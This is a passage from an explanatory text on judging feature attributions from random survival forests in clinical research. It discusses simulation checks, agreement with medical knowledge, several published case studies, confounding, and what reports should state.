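The attributions from steps 6 and 7 differ because of both the forest and the software. To separate the two, the analyst can explain the same forest again with many more sampled orders and a larger background sample. If the result hardly changes, the remaining gap comes from the forest. If the output being explained is H(t), the analyst can instead compute exact values from the trees. The software is easiest to check with an additive model. As Anokhina and colleagues note, the exact attribution in a linear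 model is the coefficient times the difference between the person's value and the average, so any other result indicates a sampling error or a bug.

The analyst needs to repeat the whole procedure because results from one simulated dataset can be misleading. For each feature, the analyst should record the average error at each time point and how much the error varies between runs. It also helps to count the runs in which a feature with no effect ranks above the feature with the weakest real effect. With 100 runs, an observed share of 5 percent has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish an occasional mistake from a frequent one.

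Errors on the simulated data can guide the real analysis. If the forest recovers only half of a planted effect on average, it may also halve an effect of that size in the real data. If doubling the number of simulated patients removes most of the error, the real study is probably too small for reliable attributions. If the error stays the same, the forest's settings or the correlations between features are more likely causes, and the analyst can change them one at a time.

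The test covers only the kinds of effects in the simulation formula. A forest that recovers five additive effects may still miss an interaction, or an effect that appears only above a threshold. The analyst should run the test with several formulas, including at least one that would change the study's conclusions if it described the real data.

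## Comparing attributions with medical knowledge

The true hazard function for real patients is unknown, so researchers cannot check a forest trained on clinical data the way they check one trained on simulated data. They usually compare its top features with the risk factors that doctors already know, and treat a match as a sign that the forest and its explanation are sound. A match is weaker evidence the more often a faulty forest would produce the same one.

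### Bilirubin in liver disease

In a 2008 paper, Ishwaran and colleagues grew 1,000 trees on data from the 312 patients in the primary biliary cirrhosis trial. They measured each feature's importance by sending patients down a random branch at each split on that feature. Of 17 features, bilirubin ranked first, with almost twice the importance of age, which came second. Bilirubin is a waste product of old red blood cells that builds up in the blood when the liver is damaged. They called the result consistent with biology, since doctors use bilirubin to test liver function.

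Suppose an analyst believes beforehand that a forest has a 70 percent chance of being free of serious errors. Suppose also that a sound forest would rank bilirubin first 95 percent of the time. A flawed forest, with a miscoded column or many splits on noise, might still do so 70 percent of the time, because bilirubin is a strong enough predictor to rank first despite most mistakes. Finding bilirubin first then raises the analyst's confidence only from 70 to 76 percent, while finding it lower would cut that confidence to 28 percent. Under these assumptions, a ranking that conflicts with medical knowledge changes the analyst's confidence much more than one that agrees with it.

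Agreement with medical knowledge on the top-ranked features is also little evidence that the lower ranks, where the interesting claims often are, are correct. An error in the column for a weak predictor would leave bilirubin in first place.

### Two plausible answers in heart failure

Krzyziński and colleagues compared explanations for 299 heart failure patients from two hospitals in Faisalabad, Pakistan. They used only eight features, which earlier results had ranked as most important, so the rankings were likely to look sensible from the start. Permuting ejection fraction raised the forest's integrated Brier score by 0.0456, and permuting serum creatinine, a marker of kidney function, raised it by 0.0454. Both features are established markers of risk in heart failure. SurvSHAP(t) ranked one of them first 260 times, which is 87 percent if the researchers explained all 299 patients. Random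 rankings would do so 25 percent of the time.

Unlike SurvSHAP(t), permutation importance depends on the observed outcomes, so the agreement between the two methods is good evidence that this forest relies on these features. It is weaker evidence about heart failure in general, because both methods explain the same forest trained on the same patients.

The researchers also explained a Cox model. SurvSHAP(t) most often ranked age first, in line with the model's permutation importance. SurvLIME most often ranked serum sodium first, although it was third from last by permutation importance. One likely reason is that SurvLIME rankings are often based on each coefficient multiplied by the patient's value. Blood sodium is around 137 millimoles per liter in most people, so a coefficient of −0.04 gives a product of about 5.5 in size, while a coefficient of 0.05 for age gives only 3.0 for a 60-year-old.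 But patients' sodium levels typically differ by only about 4 millimoles per liter, which changes the log-hazard by 0.16, while a 12-year age difference changes it by 0.6.

A cardiologist might still accept the SurvLIME ranking, because low sodium is a known warning sign in heart failure. Only the comparison with the model's permutation importance shows the problem.

For one patient, the explanations of the forest and the Cox model also differed on platelets. Krzyziński and colleagues suggest that a physician could use such differences to judge which prediction is more adequate. This is risky because the less accurate model may have the more familiar explanation.

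### Two women with breast cancer

In the tutorial part of their overview, Langbein and colleagues explained a forest's predictions for two women from the German breast cancer data. One was 80, with 30 affected lymph nodes and no measurable progesterone receptor. Her cancer returned or she died after 471 days. The other was 47, with two affected nodes and a progesterone receptor level of 264, and had received hormone therapy. She was still free of recurrence when her follow-up ended after 2,539 days.

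SurvSHAP(t) attributed the first woman's poor predicted survival mainly to her lymph nodes, receptor level and age, and the second woman's good predicted survival to the same three features and her hormone therapy. SurvLIME's lists of important features overlapped with SurvSHAP(t)'s only for lymph nodes and tumor size. SurvLIME's values were close to zero, and its surrogate model's survival curve was far from the forest's for the first woman and fit it only moderately well for the second.

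SurvLIME also gave tumor size a positive influence on both women's predicted survival. Read as a coefficient, this means that larger tumors improve survival, which contradicts medical knowledge and the forest's average curves. The researchers made most of their explanations with survex, so the error may come from the missing intercept and distorted weights described earlier.

*Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* recommends supporting SHAP results with other methods, such as LIME and permutation importance. Disagreement between methods is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which one is wrong. In both of these examples, the error is more likely to come from SurvLIME.

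### What three clinical papers report

In *Chorionic Gonadotropin Beta 7 is a marker of immune evasion in cancer*, McKellar, Pineda and colleagues (2025) trained a forest on patients with advanced bladder cancer who had all received atezolizumab, a drug that helps the immune system attack tumors. The nine features included the activity of CGB7, a gene for part of the pregnancy hormone hCG.

*Machine learning prediction of tuberculosis mortality* (Adeboye, Georgeleen and colleagues, 2026) used data on 910 patients from one South African clinic, 119 of whom died. The third paper, *Survival Meets Classification*, predicts five chronic diseases from electronic health records.

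| | Bladder cancer | Tuberculosis | Chronic diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output explained | Mortality, and survival at several times | Not stated | Yes-or-no prediction |
| Background sample | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Software | fastshap, 1,000 repetitions | survex | KernelExplainer from shap |
| Forest's C-index on test patients | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.71 to 0.74 |
| Compared with a Cox model | Yes | Yes | No |
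| Ranking checked in a second cohort | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Ranking checked by refitting | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

Without knowing the background sample, a reader cannot tell which patients an attribution compares someone with. The bladder cancer paper is the most complete of the three. It also states that the software adjusted the values so that they sum to the prediction.

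An expected feature ranking is weak evidence that a model predicts well, as the tuberculosis paper shows. Adeboye and colleagues found that sex, disease class (whether the infection is in the lungs), weight and age were among the most influential features, and they write that the predictors align with known risk factors. But the forest's C-index was 0.518, barely better than guessing, and the Cox model's was 0.507. The forest's integrated Brier score was 0.252, about what a constant prediction of 50 percent would get. The paper also reports a much better score, 0.815, on a related measure of ranking at fixed times, which is hard to reconcile with the C-index. Age, sex and weight predict death in many diseases, so a researcher could have named most of these features without fitting a forest.

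In *Survival Meets Classification*, a panel of three physicians helped choose features they considered risk factors for the diseases or signs of them. The panel later reviewed the forest's top features and largely agreed with them. This check is circular, because even a random ranking of those features would have put plausible risk factors on top.

The paper also compared its explanations with those from SurvSHAP (a different method from SurvSHAP(t)), which groups patients by their survival curves and explains classifiers trained to predict the group. The two methods shared 18 of their top 20 features. Each model has roughly 30 features, so two random lists of 20 would share about 13.

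### Agreement with a Cox model

Fitting a Cox model to the same patients tests whether a ranking depends on the forest's algorithm, but it does not test the data, which both models share. *Survival Determinants and Sociodemographic Disparities in Early-Onset Non–Small Cell Lung Cancer* compares a Cox model (C-index 0.774) with a forest (C-index 0.765). In both, SHAP ranked cancer stage, radiation therapy, household income and the time from diagnosis to treatment highest.

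Two models can agree on such a list because both learn the same bias. Suppose radiation has no effect and starts two months after diagnosis. Of 100 patients, 20 die before then, and 40 of the other 80 receive radiation. By the end of the first year, half of each group of 40 has died. Survival is 20 out of 40, or 50 percent, with radiation and 20 out of 60, or 33 percent, without it. Any model that treats radiation as a feature known at diagnosis would learn that it protects patients, because only those who lived long enough could receive it.

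Prescriptions cause a similar problem because they can be a sign of severe disease, as chemotherapy was in the earlier example. *Explainable machine learning model of coronary artery disease combined with diabetes* lists diuretics and digitalis among its forest's best predictors, and doctors often give these drugs to patients with heart failure. A Cox model could rely on the same prescriptions.

The Cox model's hazard ratios are not a causal standard either. Langbein and colleagues explain that the hazard at a late time concerns only people who have survived until then. The treated and untreated survivors may no longer be comparable, even in a randomized trial.

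### Unexpected features

CGB7 was an unexpectedly important feature in the bladder cancer forest, which could be a discovery or an artifact. It ranked behind only performance status, a rating of how well patients manage daily activities, and about level with the number of mutations in the tumor, a known predictor of response to such drugs. Higher CGB7 activity went with shorter survival. One possible explanation is that hCG, which helps the mother's immune system tolerate the fetus, protects tumors in a similar way. In two sets of bladder tumors, immune genes were less active in tumors with active CGB7.

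Several details weaken the evidence from the forest:

- McKellar and colleagues had already found the link between CGB7 and survival in these patients before they built the forest, so its ranking is not an independent confirmation.
- They chose the forest's settings from 10,608 combinations by minimizing the error on the test patients as well as the out-of-bag error. The test error of 35.6 percent is therefore probably too optimistic.
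- In a Cox model with the other clinical features, a tenfold increase in CGB7 activity raised the hazard by 48 percent (p = 0.026). After correction for testing several variables, the figure was 0.093.
- The forest did not include the number of immune cells in the tumor. CGB7 may therefore be a marker of tumors that immune cells rarely enter, whether or not it keeps them out.

The paper presents CGB7 as a predictor of response to immunotherapy. Every patient received the drug, so the data cannot show whether CGB7 makes the drug less effective or indicates a worse outlook under any treatment. McKellar and colleagues call for more patient datasets and for experiments on what the protein does.

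Sometimes the features have no medical meaning that a doctor could judge. Nagai, Homma and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging large scale deep learning models for diagnosis and visual outcome prediction*, used a forest to predict vision loss in retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited eye disease, from numerical features that a neural network had extracted from photographs of the retina. The top features have names such as 466 and 839. Heatmaps of the image areas that mattered highlighted the macula, which is responsible for sharp central vision, in eyes that later lost vision. That is plausible, but the heatmaps show only where the relevant information lies, and a doctor still cannot name the sign that the forest uses.

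### From attribution to cause

An attribution compares a patient's prediction with the predictions for a background sample, whereas a causal effect compares what would happen to the same people under two values of a feature, such as with and without a drug. The two can differ even if the forest predicts perfectly. For example, bilirubin predicts well because it reflects liver damage, but removing it from the blood would not repair the liver.

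A real effect can also be missing from the attributions. If a drug improves survival only by improving kidney function, and the forest uses a kidney measurement taken after treatment began, splitting on the drug may not improve the forest's predictions. If the forest never splits on the drug, the drug's marginal attribution is zero.

A treatment with strong causal evidence can still receive small attributions, as hormone therapy does in the German breast cancer data. Randomized trials have established that tamoxifen, the drug used, prevents recurrences in tumors with estrogen receptors and does little for other tumors. In the forest, hormone therapy's time-averaged attributions ranged only from about −0.025 to 0.05, compared with −0.2 to 0.1 for lymph nodes, a marker of how far the cancer has spread.

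The forest's predictions fit the trial evidence better than this ranking suggests. Langbein and colleagues found that hormone therapy raised average predicted recurrence-free survival by up to about 10 percentage points. Between days 500 and 1,200, hormone therapy's strongest interaction was with the estrogen receptor, as expected from the trials. But all its interactions were weak, and the H-statistic used to measure them has no standard threshold or general significance test.

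The Shapley value for treatment measures a difference from the average prediction, so it is not the treatment effect, even in a randomized trial. The difference between the forest's partial dependence curves with and without treatment is a better estimate of that effect, provided that all other features were measured before treatment.

Other kinds of evidence answer narrower questions:

| Evidence | What it supports if the result holds | What it leaves open |
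|---|---|---|
| Refits on resampled patients | The ranking doesn't depend on a few patients or on random steps | Bias that affects the whole study |
| Cox model on the same patients | The pattern doesn't depend on the forest's algorithm | Confounding and errors in the shared data |
| Second cohort, with a new forest and new attributions | The association exists elsewhere | Confounding that occurs in both places |
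| Randomized trial that changes the feature | Changing the feature changes survival | Whether the forest estimates the size of the effect correctly |

Researchers usually use external cohorts to test a model's predictions rather than its explanations. *Development and validation of a prognostic model for stage IV breast cancer* validated its model on 67 patients from a cancer center and describes computing SHAP values on the test data. A model can predict well in both the development and external cohorts while relying on a marker that both share. For CGB7, the most informative study would randomly assign patients to immunotherapy or another treatment and test whether the benefit of immunotherapy depends on the gene's activity. Nobody can randomize age or sex, so researchers have to rely on biological evidence and careful control of confounding for such features.

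### What a report should state

Many clinical AI papers do not explain their models. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* reviewed 169 studies and found that only 16 reported an explanation method. It also warns that using SHAP does not by itself make an explanation stable or clinically meaningful. Explanations are more common in sepsis research, where *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* found them in 64 studies, but most of these only ranked features across all patients.

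Papers can also describe the method incorrectly. *Interpretable machine learning models for bladder cancer overall survival prediction*, which uses boosted trees, describes SurvSHAP(t) both as a measure of prediction error and as a way to divide the cumulative hazard. SurvSHAP(t)'s developers define it as a way to divide the predicted survival probability.

Some papers on models other than survival forests report their attribution methods more fully. *Risk stratification for adjuvant radiotherapy in pathologic T3N0 rectal cancer* states that its background sample is the training data. *Screening Signals of Reference-Defined Metabolic Syndrome Using HbA1c and LDL Cholesterol* states which patients' predictions it explains, the output scale and the software versions, and checks the stability of its ranking by resampling patients.

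A report on a survival forest should state:

1. **Patients and features.** The number of patients and events, when each feature was measured relative to the start of follow-up, and who chose the features.
2. **The forest.** The software version, number of trees, splitting rule and tuning procedure, with the error on patients who played no part in training or tuning, next to that of a Cox model.
3. **The output.** The quantity explained, its scale, and the time points with the reason for choosing them. Langbein and colleagues note that papers often leave out this reason.
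4. **The attribution method.** The software version, the number of sampled orders or subsets, and whether the values are marginal or conditional.
5. **The comparison.** The size and composition of the background sample, its average prediction, and whether the explained patients were in the training data.
6. **Stability.** How much the attributions and ranks vary when the analyst resamples the patients and refits the forest.
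7. **Expectations.** The features that doctors expected to matter, written down before anyone saw the ranking, and every expected feature that did not appear.
8. **Outside evidence.** Results from a simulation modeled on the study, from a second cohort with newly computed attributions, and from any trial that changed one of the features.
9. **The claim.** Whether the ranking concerns prediction or cause. *Urinary organophosphate metabolites, DNA methylation aging, and heart disease mortality* does this for its survival forest, stating that the ranks reflect predictive rather than causal importance and urging caution because few events occurred.
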